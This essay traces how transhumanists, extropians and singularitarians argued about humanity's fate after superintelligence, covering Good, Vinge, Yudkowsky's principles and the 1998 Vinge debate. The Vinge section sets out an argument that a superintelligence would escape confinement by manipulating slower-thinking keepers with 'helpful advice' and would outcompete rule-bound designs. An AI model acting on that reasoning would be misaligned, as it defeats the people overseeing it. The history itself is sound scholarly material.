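# What happens to humans after superintelligence: the positions of transhumanists, extropians and singularitarians in the 1990s and 2000s

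## The people, the places they argued, and the idea they started from

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits. In the 1990s and 2000s, a small network of transhumanists, who knew one another mostly through email lists, argued about what would happen to humans once something more intelligent existed. Some called themselves extropians, after the magazine *Extropy* and the school of thought around it. From about 2000, a few called themselves singularitarians, meaning that they thought creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and worked toward it.

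They expected superintelligence, a mind of any origin that is far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Their reasons came largely from two writers. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described how machine intelligence might far surpass human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted when this would happen and called it the singularity, the name that stuck.

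### Good's intelligence explosion

Before Good, Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments by Muehlhauser (2012). Good contributed a particular mechanism, which he worked on for several years. In his 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

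Three years later, Good (1962) described the stages in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty was perhaps building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, since the human baby took billions of years to evolve and creatures in human form existed for only the last million. Anyone who could build that machine could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and one equivalent to a baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

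The version later writers cited is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine can design better machines than any human can, including machines better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine designed in turn. Good called this series the "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom ended the quotation just before it in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*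 (2005).

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition establishes only the first step. For the series to continue quickly, each improvement must be no harder for the machine making it than the previous one was for its predecessor. If the difficulty of design grows faster than the designers' skill, progress slows. Good had partly recognised this in 1962, when he wondered in a note whether a brain above a certain size might meet insurmountable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If it did, he expected any explosion to come from "specially bred men and women", who might then break through the ceiling for the machines. He also asked whether a selfish machine would want to design its own replacement, and answered that people could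 let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. One of the volume's editors added in brackets that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he was saying only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. His attitude to the prospect was mixed. He opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early, although in 1959 he had written that the explosion might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In 1962 he wanted the world to end up with a single machine controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

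### Vinge's 1993 paper

Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. The magazine *Whole Earth Review* carried a slightly changed version that winter under the title *Technological Singularity* (1993). He claimed that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had already spent thirty years predicting that it was thirty years away. Vinge therefore gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He called it a singularity because he thought that existing models of the future would fail at that point, a claim that others on the lists disputed at length.

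Good had written mainly about a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- People might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
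- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend on better computer hardware, and it was the steady growth of hardware that gave him his dates.

Vinge used the term intelligence amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, for the routes to superintelligence through networks and interfaces. Later writers used it more widely, for raising human intelligence by drugs, genes, implants or computer interfaces. Vinge thought IA was very likely the easier road, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans and researchers could build on that. He proposed modest projects, including chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and direct brain links for stroke patients, who would benefit greatly from even 100 bits per second. He had also hoped to find that IA was safer, but he did not. He thought that amplifying individuals would create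 "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. A creature designed from scratch might be kinder. Whether an enhanced human or a purpose-built machine would make the safer superintelligence remained one of the main disagreements among his readers.

Vinge thought that if superintelligence was possible, nobody could prevent it. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids one ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also doubted that a superintelligence could be kept confined, as Eric Drexler, the theorist of molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing by placing individual molecules), had proposed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely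 devise some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He therefore did not expect the machine to be docile, as Good had hoped, or to be a human tool at all.

These arguments are suggestive but not conclusive. The prisoner in the house has plenty of time to look for a way out, but there may not be one, and the argument from competition assumes that no agreement between governments could ever hold. Vinge was more careful about whether the event would happen at all. He allowed that the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against machine minds, might be right. Single neurons might also do far more computing than most people supposed, in which case the computers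 of 1992 fell short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. If the event was not coming, he wrote, hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s, and machines would be very powerful but would never wake up. Most participants at an August 1992 workshop he cited were less cautious, and expected hardware equal to the brain in ten to forty years.

Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, is not among his four routes, but much of the later argument is about it. Bostrom describes it in three steps. Technicians scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and photographing the slices under powerful microscopes. They use the scan to reconstruct the brain's network of neurons, and combine this with computational models of each type of neuron. Then they run the result on a powerful computer. If it works, the mind continues as software, with its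 memory and personality intact, in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed over whether the original person would have survived the procedure. An upload is also hard to classify as either IA or AI, because it is a program that originated as a human mind.

### The magazine, the lists and the institutes

Max More and Tom Morrow, originally named Tom Bell, founded *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. The Observer (1995) reported that More had come from Oxford to Los Angeles to write a doctorate on personal identity. According to Deku-shrub, who later collected the early issues, the magazine was subtitled "Vaccine For Future Shock" before it became a "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". One 47-page issue, Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993), included pieces by the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash, More on self-transformation,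 and J. Storrs Hall on computers built by nanotechnology.

More and Morrow also founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates the founding to 1992, while the Lifeboat Foundation, in *The Principles of Extropy*, dates it to 1990. In a comment at Roots of Progress, More recalled the Institute as the work of two graduate students with no money. It held conferences starting in 1994, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave the keynote at the second. But its most important service was the Extropians mailing list, which More (1997) dates to 1991 in *Extropy Institute information*.

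At first only paying members could read the list, and they were not allowed to copy its messages to anyone else. Nobody archived the early years. When Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, learned this from another member, he half-jokingly compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. The evidence for what extropians thought before about 1996 is therefore the magazine and what people remembered afterwards. Messages from 1996 on are plentiful, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* began with some 130,000 of them.

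Not everyone on the Extropians list was an extropian. More (1998) announced in *META* that the list would split in two. One half was reserved for Institute members who did not want to keep debating their basic values, and the other was open to "Extropian, non-Extropian, and anti-Extropian alike". A post on the list is therefore evidence of its author's opinion, not of an extropian doctrine.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association early in 1998. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to make the subject academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics had seen in earlier groups. Bostrom is therefore describing his own side when he tells this history. In 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build a self-improving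 AI. He also ran SL4, a mailing list for people who already took such prospects for granted. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling ideas about the future are.

Few people were behind all this organisation. According to *The Subculture*, a chapter on the extropians, their community grew from a few dozen to a couple of hundred around the time of the Institute's founding. Before the first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, Russell Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, could invite the entire Extropians list to his house, along with the cypherpunks, a neighbouring list of cryptography enthusiasts. Traffic on the Extropians list varied widely. The weekly figures that NetSurfer (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics*, during a quiet spell that June, show 24 messages from 21 people, while the *Extropians* archive for all of August 2000 holds 1,633. The World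 Transhumanist Association claimed about 3,000 members by 2005, but far fewer people wrote the arguments, and the same names recur across venues: More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg. Vinge himself joined in when some of them debated his idea in September 1998 (*15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*).

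### Three questions and four outcomes

People in these debates often failed to separate three questions: what will happen to humans, what would be good, and what one should work for. All three appear in four sentences of Good's 1959 report. He predicts that machines will take over science and technology, observes that the result may be Utopia or extermination, and ends with an instruction, that the important thing will be to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

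What a person predicts, what they want and what they recommend can differ. Vinge predicted that the human era would end. Given the choice, he would have had humans "become their own successors" and those who remained unaltered treated benignly. He recommended research on intelligence amplification (IA), though he was not sure that it was any safer. His belief that nobody could prevent the Singularity largely linked these positions, because it left only the choice of how to begin. Someone who rejects that belief can accept his forecast of what superintelligence would do and conclude that it should not be built. Similarly, a person who predicts that machines will supplant humanity need not welcome it.

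Four outcomes cover most of what people predicted, hoped for or feared. In enhancement, humans become superintelligent by amplifying or uploading their minds. In coexistence, unmodified humans continue to live alongside minds far beyond their own. In replacement, machines take humanity's place as successors that humans can accept. In extinction, superintelligence destroys humanity, and nothing about the result makes up for the loss.

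## Extropian, transhumanist, singularitarian and posthumanist: what the words meant

These four words mostly describe what a person valued or was working for, not which of the four outcomes that person expected. Two transhumanists could expect opposite things of superintelligence, and so could two singularitarians. The people who used the words wrote formal definitions and revised them every few years, but did not quite agree with one another. Some of the disagreements are trivial, but others determine whether someone who would accept human extinction for the sake of something better was a transhumanist.

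### Transhumanist, transhuman and posthuman

"Transhumanist" was the broadest of the labels. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote an essay called "Transhumanism" in the 1950s, but he thought man would stay man, however far he surpassed himself. In *Extropy* in 1990, More used the word for philosophies that aim at a "posthuman condition". According to Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, this aim separates his view from Huxley's.

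The same FAQ quotes two shorter definitions, by Sandberg and Hanson. Sandberg defines transhumanism as the philosophy that people "can and should" develop to higher levels by rational methods, which is a recommendation. Hanson defines it as the idea that new technologies will probably change the world so much, within a century or two, that our descendants will in many ways no longer be human. This is only a forecast, and someone who dreaded the future could agree with it. More saw that the word was being used in both senses. In *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, he offered a separate definition for anyone who needed one free of values, as the view that people will be able, in the next couple of centuries, to extend their lives, augment their intelligence and redesign themselves.

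The World Transhumanist Association kept values in its definition of transhumanism. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which the Association published, Bostrom (2003) first defined transhumanism as a movement that affirms "the possibility and desirability of fundamentally improving the human condition" through "widely available" technologies that eliminate ageing and enhance human capacities. His second definition was the study of the potential benefits and dangers of such technologies. A critic could practise transhumanism in this second sense without wanting the technologies, but Bostrom reserved the word "transhumanist" for someone who advocates transhumanism.

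Transhumanists hoped to become posthuman, a word they also defined in more than one way. Bostrom defined posthumans as possible future beings whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that they are "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". He thought they might be enhanced uploads, biological humans after many cumulative changes, or completely synthetic artificial intelligences. He added that the word does not imply that no humans are left. The Extropy Institute, however, used "posthuman" for what humans could become if they removed the limits of the human condition. In a lexicon he sent to the Extropians list, More (2001) similarly described posthumans as persons with unprecedented capacities who are "self-programming" and "potentially immortal".

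The two accounts differ over an AI built from scratch. Bostrom would count it as posthuman if it were capable enough, but it is hard to see how it could qualify on the Institute's account, since it was never human. A "posthuman future" in Bostrom's sense might therefore contain nobody who had ever been human, and a transhumanist who looked forward to a posthuman future might have meant the term in either sense.

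Bostrom and the Institute agreed that becoming posthuman required technology. Bostrom complained that some writers treated it as something people could do by changing their idea of themselves, and called this "a confusion or corruption of the original meaning". The Institute ruled out psychic contacts, extraterrestrials and divine gifts as means of becoming posthuman. It expected posthumans to have more potential for good or bad than humans, just as humans have more than other primates, but it did not expect them to be perfect.

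The meaning of "transhuman" was less settled. The futurist FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, introduced it as shorthand for "transitional human". His signs of transhumanity included plastic surgery, intensive use of telecommunications, a globetrotting life, androgyny and the absence of religious belief. Bostrom doubted that having a lot of plastic surgery brings anyone closer to being posthuman. He defined a transhuman as an intermediate form between the human and the posthuman, and thought the concept too vague to settle whether people with modern medicine already qualify. Under the definition in More's lexicon, a committed transhumanist is already transhuman, because the term means someone "actively preparing for becoming posthuman" who plans ahead and takes every current option for self-enhancement.

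Bostrom said reporters often made the mistake of writing that transhumanists "claim to be transhuman". He pointed out that believing everyone should someday have the chance to grow beyond present limits is not a claim to be more advanced than one's neighbours. That is a fair reply for the World Transhumanist Association. But the Extropy Institute's FAQ states that "we are transhuman to the extent that we seek to become posthuman" and act to prepare for it, so a reporter who had been talking to extropians was not making a mistake.

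### Extropian

Morrow coined "extropy" in January 1988 as the opposite of entropy. Version 3.0 of the movement's founding text, *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998), defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Extropians seek to increase it. The Institute later explained that extropy is only a metaphor for a set of values, that nobody can measure it, and that older definitions may have misled people. Entropy can serve extropian ends, as when the sun burns its nuclear fuel and makes life on Earth possible.

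More called extropianism a specific "brand" of transhumanist thinking, and seven principles define the brand:

- Perpetual Progress: seeking more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and the removal of limits on what a person can become.
- Self-Transformation: improving oneself morally, intellectually and physically, including by augmenting the brain.
- Practical Optimism: acting on positive expectations, in place of both faith and pessimism.
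- Intelligent Technology: using science to overcome "natural" limits.
- Open Society: favouring free speech, experiment and decentralised power.
- Self-Direction: thinking independently, taking responsibility and respecting others.
- Rational Thinking: preferring reason and criticism to dogma.

The 1995 version had only five principles, including Spontaneous Order, which More tied explicitly to the free market. In 1998 he replaced it with Open Society and wrote that extropians do not treat any particular economic structure as an ultimate end.

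More intended the principles to leave people's beliefs about the future open. He wrote that the document "deliberately does not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or conclusions", and the word "singularity" does not occur in it. An extropian could think Vinge's prediction absurd. The document does, however, describe humans as a transitional stage between an animal past and a posthuman future, in which people develop alongside their machines and finally integrate the technology into themselves. Of the four outcomes, this is enhancement. Since More also centred the philosophy on "our well being", a person who wanted machines to flourish at humanity's expense would have found it hard to accept.

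The Institute thought other kinds of transhumanism were incompatible with its own only if they clearly rejected one of its principles. Its example was a ruling elite that forced people to adopt a technological augmentation. Such an elite might produce posthumans faster than anyone else, but it would violate the principles of Self-Direction and Open Society. By the time of this FAQ, the Institute had replaced the word "Extropianism" with "the philosophy of extropy", partly because it thought "isms" were prone to become closed systems.

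### Singularitarian: from believer to activist

Some people on the Extropians list wanted to promote the singularity without the rest of this philosophy. In November 1996, Yudkowsky told others not to mention the word "Extropian" unless they had to, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". In October 2000, Elaine Walker urged the other members to reread an older version of the Extropian Principles, which she found easier to remember and even to chant. Yudkowsky replied by asking what she thought of the principles he had written for singularitarians.

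That word came from Mark Plus, whom More's lexicon also credits with "evoluture", a half-serious name for an organism that evolved rather than being created. When More circulated the lexicon in December 2001, he listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had not yet tried to add. Yudkowsky sent in an entry less than an hour and a half later. He wrote that Plus had coined the term in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", and that it now meant a "Singularity activist" or "friend of the Singularity".

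The new meaning dates from 1 January 2000, when Yudkowsky (2000) set out in *The Singularitarian Principles* to replace the old one. The text, which he revised in April 2001, quotes the earlier definition slightly differently, as one who *advocates the idea* that technological progress will cause a singularity. In either wording, the old term described an attitude to an idea. Yudkowsky wanted "Singularity" to mean the event itself and the ending to mean someone who actively works for it. He defined a singularitarian as a person who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence by technology is desirable "and who works to that end".

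He had first tried to write principles that would be absolute tests and apply even to a singularitarian AI. Most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. Four did not, and he called these definitional: Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. He called the other five (Apotheosis, Solidarity, Intelligence, Independence and Nonsuppression) descriptive, meaning that most singularitarians agreed with them but a member could reject any of them. He also denied having any special authority to define the principles.

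### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity sets few limits on what a singularitarian believes. Yudkowsky allowed that one might expect enormously accelerated economic progress that ends poverty, another might expect the planet's mass to become computers that house every human in a private paradise, and a third might refuse to guess. He thought these differences should hardly affect what anyone did, since all three should divide their efforts in about the same way. But he considered the habit of imagining a mind much greater than one's own formative, and believed it would gradually make a person more rational.

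The differences probably matter more than that. If the result will be good whoever brings it about, it makes sense to hurry, but if it depends on how somebody designs the first AI, the design deserves most of the effort and hurrying may be a mistake. In his own work on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky assumed that the design mattered a great deal.

Yudkowsky used Activism to distinguish his singularitarians from Plus's. He treated it as a matter of degree, giving rough scores of 25% for helping when an opportunity came along, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for full-scale planning to create them. The scores measured dedication rather than results. He admitted that for many people at the time, activism might consist simply of waiting for something to do, but they still qualified if they were willing to act.

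Ultratechnology requires the singularity to be a natural event that people cause by technological means. Yudkowsky distinguished technology, which works by pressing a button, from magic, which works by chanting a spell, and called the singularity "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He insisted that greater intelligence come from better hardware rather than new personal philosophies, much as Bostrom insisted on changes to brains and bodies. A singularitarian could have religious motives if they did not affect the engineering, but Yudkowsky thought someone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call himself an Armageddonist. He was strict partly for public relations, because he expected the movement to attract "a lot of loonies" once it became known.

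He also used this principle to distinguish the singularity from destiny. If it would come regardless of what people did, he argued, it would not be a natural event, and nobody would need to work for it. His ally Worley was less careful. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, a short guide he edited for readers who already knew transhumanist ideas, Worley wrote that singularitarians consider the singularity inevitable and therefore concentrate on making it safe. He added that if it had not occurred by 2030, an existential disaster had probably prevented it, so by "inevitable" he must have meant inevitable unless civilisation collapses first. On that reading, the two positions are close, because a singularitarian can still affect how soon the singularity comes, how safely, and whether the disaster comes before it.

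Globalism concerns who the singularity is for. Yudkowsky asked his readers to consider a woman who thinks that the first person to upload will win everything and exclude everyone else, and who wants to be that person. The event she is trying to cause would qualify as the singularity, but he called her "a posthumanist, but not a Singularitarian" because the singularity she wants is private. He didn't define "posthumanist" further, but from the example it seems to mean anyone who seeks posthuman powers, regardless of what happens to everyone else.

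Yudkowsky held that a singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate she expects for the majority of humanity. He did not require altruism. "You can be in it for the godhood," he wrote, as long as you believe that godhood is available to everyone else. He compared singularitarians to libertarians, who may act for selfish reasons, for moral reasons or on an astrologer's advice, but have to advocate liberty for everyone. Someone who wants liberty only for himself, he argued, might equally well favour a dictatorship.

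Yudkowsky thought the idea of a private singularity was factually mistaken. He argued that forces on that scale would treat all humans alike, as a tidal wave sweeps across a pond whatever is in it, and that if a Friendly AI did respect individual choices, it would respect everyone's. He still made Globalism part of the definition, in case people who believed otherwise hijacked the name, in which event he wrote that others would call singularitarians Nazis and be correct.

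### Hard cases

A person who predicts a singularity and does nothing about it is a singularitarian by Plus's definition but not by Yudkowsky's. Worley agreed with Yudkowsky, writing that a person can think the singularity will occur without being a singularitarian. The line is hard to draw in practice because Yudkowsky judged people by their will. An idle believer behaves the same way as a dedicated activist who has nothing to do yet, and only the person himself knows which he is.

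Vinge himself is harder to classify. He did more than believe in the event, since he recommended research that might bring it about. But Yudkowsky's definition requires finding greater-than-human intelligence desirable, and Vinge's 1993 paper reads more as if he were making the best of something he could not prevent.

A person may also believe in the singularity and fight it. Such a person would be a singularitarian under Plus's definition, at least as Yudkowsky reported it in 2001, which is a good reason to prefer the newer definition. Worley asked readers who were frightened by the prospect to help develop safe versions of the technologies rather than block the work, so that they would have a better chance of living on much as before while others transcended.

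The would-be first upload fails Yudkowsky's test by design, but it is less clear whether she is a transhumanist. Bostrom would say she is not, since he wanted the technologies to be widely available and classed a future in which only a tiny fraction of humans enjoyed posthumanity as an existential risk. Under the Extropian Principles, the answer depends on how she uses her lead. Max More asked extropians to respect other people's self-direction and to prefer "trade not domination", but he also wrote that benevolence does not oblige anyone to sacrifice their interests. She could therefore upload first, keep the gains and remain a good extropian, as long as she did not use her power to rule others.

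Her case also shows how much Globalism depends on belief. A second woman might race just as hard to be the first upload, and do exactly the same things each day, but be convinced that everyone else will soon be able to follow and be glad of it. She would be a singularitarian. If both women are wrong about what follows, the label would have been no guide to what their neighbours should expect from either of them. Yudkowsky also counted as singularitarians people who think that the first group to develop AI will control the universe, provided they are willing to let a fellow singularitarian develop it instead. Humanity as a whole gains nothing from their willingness to let somebody else win.

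Finally, Yudkowsky explicitly allowed that a singularitarian could expect the singularity to exterminate humanity and think that something better would follow, as long as she accepted extermination for herself too. He wrote that "you have to believe that it'll exterminate you too", so someone who expected the same extermination but planned to escape it would not qualify. Elsewhere in the *Principles*, he argued that such an outcome might still be a goal for all of humanity to share.

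The libertarian analogy is weakest here. Most people would like to have liberty, so advocating it for everyone at least offers them something they want. Extermination offers its victims nothing, and they are no better off because one of its advocates is prepared to die with them. Yudkowsky would have answered that Globalism was a matter of definition and had "nothing to do with morality". But he had also cited the danger of hijacking as a reason to include it, and the rule keeps out only the selfish upload. It still admits a sincere exterminator, whom the movement's critics might also fear.

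She is not a transhumanist in Bostrom's sense either, because extinction does not improve the human condition, and he held that transhumanists have a moral duty to reduce the risk of it. She could qualify under the definition in More's lexicon, which is seeking to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, guided by "life-promoting values". She could say that the machines would be intelligent life and that she was promoting it, though More probably did not have her in mind.

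### How the labels nested

Singularitarians generally considered themselves transhumanists. Worley described them as "part of the larger group of Transhumanists". He wrote that they had grown out of the transhumanist community, as the extropians had, but more on technological than philosophical grounds. He told newcomers to read a transhumanist FAQ first and thought that most questions about singularitarians were really questions about transhumanists. In his view, singularitarians differed from other transhumanists by choosing to work only on technologies that led to the singularity. They left everything else for afterwards, when it would either be pointless or develop much faster. A singularitarian would tell a transhumanist who planned to spend a career on slowing ageing that a superintelligence could do it sooner.

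Bostrom also listed extropianism and singularitarianism among several "currents" within transhumanism, alongside Pearce's project of abolishing suffering through biotechnology. He described singularitarians as transhumanists who focus on technologies that could produce smarter-than-human intelligence. He warned that the currents were not always sharply defined, and a person could belong to more than one. Many transhumanists were neither extropians nor singularitarians. Bostrom reported that transhumanists disagreed widely about how probable Vinge's scenario was, and the Extropy Institute noted that some did not consider the singularity a useful notion.

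This arrangement describes where the people came from better than what the definitions entail. Nearly all the early singularitarians were transhumanists because they had come across the idea on transhumanist lists. But Yudkowsky required only that a singularitarian want greater-than-human intelligence and work for it on terms that included everyone. Someone who wanted a benevolent AI to end war and disease but hoped people would otherwise stay as they are would pass his four tests, even with no interest in becoming posthuman. Yudkowsky addressed an aside to readers who had gone "directly to Singularitarianism without stopping off at transhumanism along the way".

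### The looser use

The strict definition did not last long outside the circle that wrote it. Worley treated the *Principles* as Yudkowsky's ideas about what singularitarians should be like, and called his own short definition about as official as any got. No organization could enforce either. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page*, a collection of links, listed Yudkowsky's site alongside a Singularity Club that described itself as a mutual aid society for "Transtopian Singularitarians".

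The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a much larger audience. A chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", describes his own vision of technology improving the world. According to the entry *Singularitarianism* on LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded, this was one of several uses that did not imply Yudkowsky's principles. Other writers associated the word with expanding one's mind by merging with technology, and some applied it to anyone who predicts a singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the activist sense should call themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

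The widest of these uses is close to Plus's original one. In *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, Cannon (2016) reported that people often assumed he was a singularitarian when they learned he was a transhumanist or heard him speak enthusiastically about Moore's Law. He declined the label, which he took to mean someone who advocates the idea of the technological singularity.

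## Whether anything can be said about life after the singularity

Enhancement, coexistence, replacement and extinction all describe a time when superintelligence already exists. If existing models of the future fail completely at that point, as Vinge's choice of the word "singularity" implied, nobody can forecast any of the four or say which is likelier. Yet Vinge also predicted in his 1993 paper that the human era would end, which is a forecast about what happens after the singularity. Whether he could consistently hold both views depends on what he meant by "singularity", a word other people used differently.

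### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these uses into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it. MIRI (2007), then called the Singularity Institute, published the essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, on its blog.

The core claim of accelerating change is that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes, while technological progress speeds up further progress. The strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so people can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and John Smart as advocates, and Alvin Toffler with a question mark. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity"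 in roughly this sense by the 1950s. Vinge quoted him in 1993 but remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event.

This school allows the most confident predictions, but they are about machines. A curve of computing power might show when a computer will match a human brain, but forecasting whether people will merge with the computer, live beside it or die because of it requires a further assumption, for example that people will adopt the new technologies as they adopted the old ones.

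Vinge was the only advocate Yudkowsky named for the event horizon school. The school argues that because human brains have produced all technological progress so far, the future will differ in kind from the present once technology improves on those brains. Its strong claim is that only someone at least as intelligent as a superintelligence could know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves could play as well as it does. On this view, the future after superintelligence, including what happens to humans, is "absolutely unpredictable".

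The chess example supports less than that. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will beat a beginner, knowing that its programmers built it to win. Similarly, someone who knew a superintelligence's goals might predict what would happen to humans without knowing how it would pursue those goals. The strong claim holds only if humans cannot know the goals either, and being less intelligent than the machine does not by itself prevent them from knowing.

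Yudkowsky had earlier held a version of the claim himself. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that an endless life need not be boring, but cautioned that "there is no aspect of the Singularity that is knowably understandable". That is, some present predictions might turn out to be right, but nobody can yet tell which.

The intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. In its strong form, each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Progress then runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons, and produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit. Yudkowsky counted Good and himself as advocates. The claim covers how fast and how far intelligence will grow, but doesn't specify what the resulting minds will want. In a 2007 talk, Yudkowsky said the effect on the world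 "depends on exactly what kind of minds go through the tipping point". Predictions about humans are therefore possible, but they depend on the kind of mind.

Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another while the strong claims conflicted. For example, a forecast that extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts two of the strong claims. It contradicts the event horizon claim because it makes a prediction at all, and the explosion claim because it assumes that progress keeps its present pace. He was annoyed when people mixed all three positions into "Singularity paste".

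### The 1998 discussion

Transhumanists had already spent much of September 1998 arguing about the event horizon. Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine anything properly, and wanted people to concentrate on Vinge's own claims. He invited 34 people to comment and 13 did, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Those who did not included Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler. Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that each comment could run to 1,500 words. Vinge replied to every comment, and anyone could join the discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments, but not Yudkowsky's, as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

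In his replies, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence looked achievable if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is much weaker than the "unknowable" of his talks and interviews. In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked the word.

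Hanson was less pleased with the rest of the debate. Yudkowsky thought Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract to debate without a specific model, and he had one of his own. Hanson objected that the model's assumptions were too unusual to represent what Vinge probably meant. Yudkowsky replied that Vinge was busy, and that a supporter's analysis counted too. On 16 September Hanson gave up, writing that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not elaborate on his opinions about how soon or how fast.

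### The insect analogy

Vinge liked to say that humans would understand posthumans no better than goldfish understand humans. Finney examined a version about insects, which runs as follows:

1. Posthumans will exceed humans in intelligence about as much as humans exceed insects.
2. Insects understand nothing about humans.
3. The gap in intelligence is what prevents them from understanding.
4. Humans will therefore understand nothing about posthumans.

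Vinge accepted the premise that compares levels of intelligence, and wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the change from a chimpanzee or a goldfish to a human. Most of his critics attacked the other premises.

Finney objected that insects probably do not understand anything and may not even be conscious, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. To make the analogy fair, he replaced understanding with something insects do have, a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly behaves as if large animals are possible threats. Some humans do try to catch butterflies, so this model is correct as far as it goes. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for a long time with models just as crude. By analogy, humans might be able to predict some of a posthuman's behaviour, at the level of detail that humans can grasp, even if they never follow its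 thoughts.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be known, but it is not very reassuring. A butterfly that avoids large animals cannot anticipate a motorway or an insecticide, which may matter more to it than a child with a net. Insects also owe their models to evolution, which killed off many individuals whose models were worse, and humans would not have been through that process with posthumans, whom they would be meeting for the first time.

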